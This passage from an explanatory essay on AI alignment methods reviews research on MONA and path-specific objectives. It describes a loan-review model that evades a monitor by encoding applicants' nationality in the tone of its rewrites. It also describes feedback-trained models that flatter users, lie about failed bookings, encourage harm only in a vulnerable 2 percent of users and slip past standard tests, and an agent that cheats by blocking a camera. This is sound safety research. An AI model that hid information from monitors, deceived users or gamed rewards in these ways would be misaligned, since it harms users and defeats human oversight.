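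Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a language model to review loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time.

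After ordinary training, the monitor detected almost nothing to penalize, even though nationality still affected the decisions through the forbidden path. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. In one pair of rewrites, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through the tone of the text. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a route the monitor can't detect, but not that pressure from the monitor caused the model to use one.

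### Models trained on users' ratings

The closest evidence on an agent barred from influencing people comes from language models trained to please them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on these ratings.

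Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users to take drugs if they wanted encouragement, agreed with extreme political opinions, and played down the risks of harmful actions that users were considering. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

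In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users responsive to harmful encouragement and had the other 98 percent reward good advice. The model learned to recognize the 2 percent from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This weakens the suggestion that an operator can catch harmful influence by testing the trained agent in a new trial. If an agent moves the opinions of 2 percent of users by 20 points, the average moves by only 0.4 points. By comparison, the follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 2,782 people and measured the models' average effect only to within about 1.5 points either way. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original model.

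Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data before training, which helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This is what we would expect from the argument about errors in a constraint, since the filter caught lies more reliably than discouragement.

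The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe the setup with harmful actions as unrealistic. They suggest that even a small minority of real people who reward harmful answers could be enough to teach a model to give them. They also cite a study by Wen and co-authors in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

A path constraint would stop only some of these behaviours. The model that flatters a user's politics or encourages a drug habit gets a good rating because it satisfies wishes the user already has. It can get that rating without changing the user, so holding the user's preferences at their reference level removes none of its reward. The lie about the booking works by giving the user a false belief, so its reward disappears if the objective holds that belief at what it would be after an honest answer.

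### Doing without a causal graph

*MONA*, the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues described earlier, needs no causal graph, because an overseer's forecast replaces everything that happens after the current step. In the loan task, the MONA-trained model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance. The rewards and penalties were the same as in ordinary training, and the only difference was that the reward for the final decision no longer reinforced the rewriting step.

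The behaviours in Williams and colleagues' experiments can be sorted by whether MONA or a path-specific objective would remove the reward for them. The answers below are deduced from how the simulated users gave their ratings, not from tests. They assume that the user's rating is the immediate reward, and that the path-specific objective treats the user's beliefs, wishes and choices as delicate.

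| Behaviour | Source of the good rating | Removed by the path-specific objective? | Removed by MONA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a harmful habit | The user already wants encouragement | No | No |
| Agreeing with extreme politics | The user already holds the view | No | No |
| Lying about a failed booking | The user believes the lie and rates the reply at once | Yes | No |
| Playing down the risks of an action | The user acts, enjoys it and rates later replies highly | Yes | Yes |

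MONA helps least when the user who rates the reply is also the person it influences. Someone else could be the overseer and judge whether a reply is good for the user, but the agent would still have an incentive to influence that overseer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rank the ways an overseer could form this judgement by how much each depends on what actually happens. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a less restrictive one, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. If the overseer instead observes the real outcome and rewards the action for it, MONA becomes ordinary training again.

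Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested an intermediate version in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the rewriting step received the resulting score as its approval. The frozen copy never learned, so the two steps could not adapt to each other. The rewriting step still learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on it. An overseer who judges by outcomes can likewise reward influence without noticing it. This counts against a remedy the paper cites from Liang and co-authors, which is to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate an answer.

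Few experiments have tested MONA with imperfect overseers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original researchers' published data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs, while the MONA agent with a perfect overseer never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best such agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs. Heath attributes this poor performance to short training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work. The short training might also have kept the agent from finding the cheat, so the result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

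Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think that an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to find a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo played and experts first took for a mistake. In early 2025 they thought developers probably didn't need MONA yet and should first improve their monitoring, except where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA doesn't restrict what happens within a step, so a developer who uses it must decide how much counts as one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise making steps smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. A whole conversation is probably too long a step for persuasion, since the language models in the 2026 experiments moved opinions by 13 points in a median of six exchanges. If each message is a separate step, the agent has no incentive to prepare the user for a later message, but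 the overseer has to judge the influence of each message separately.
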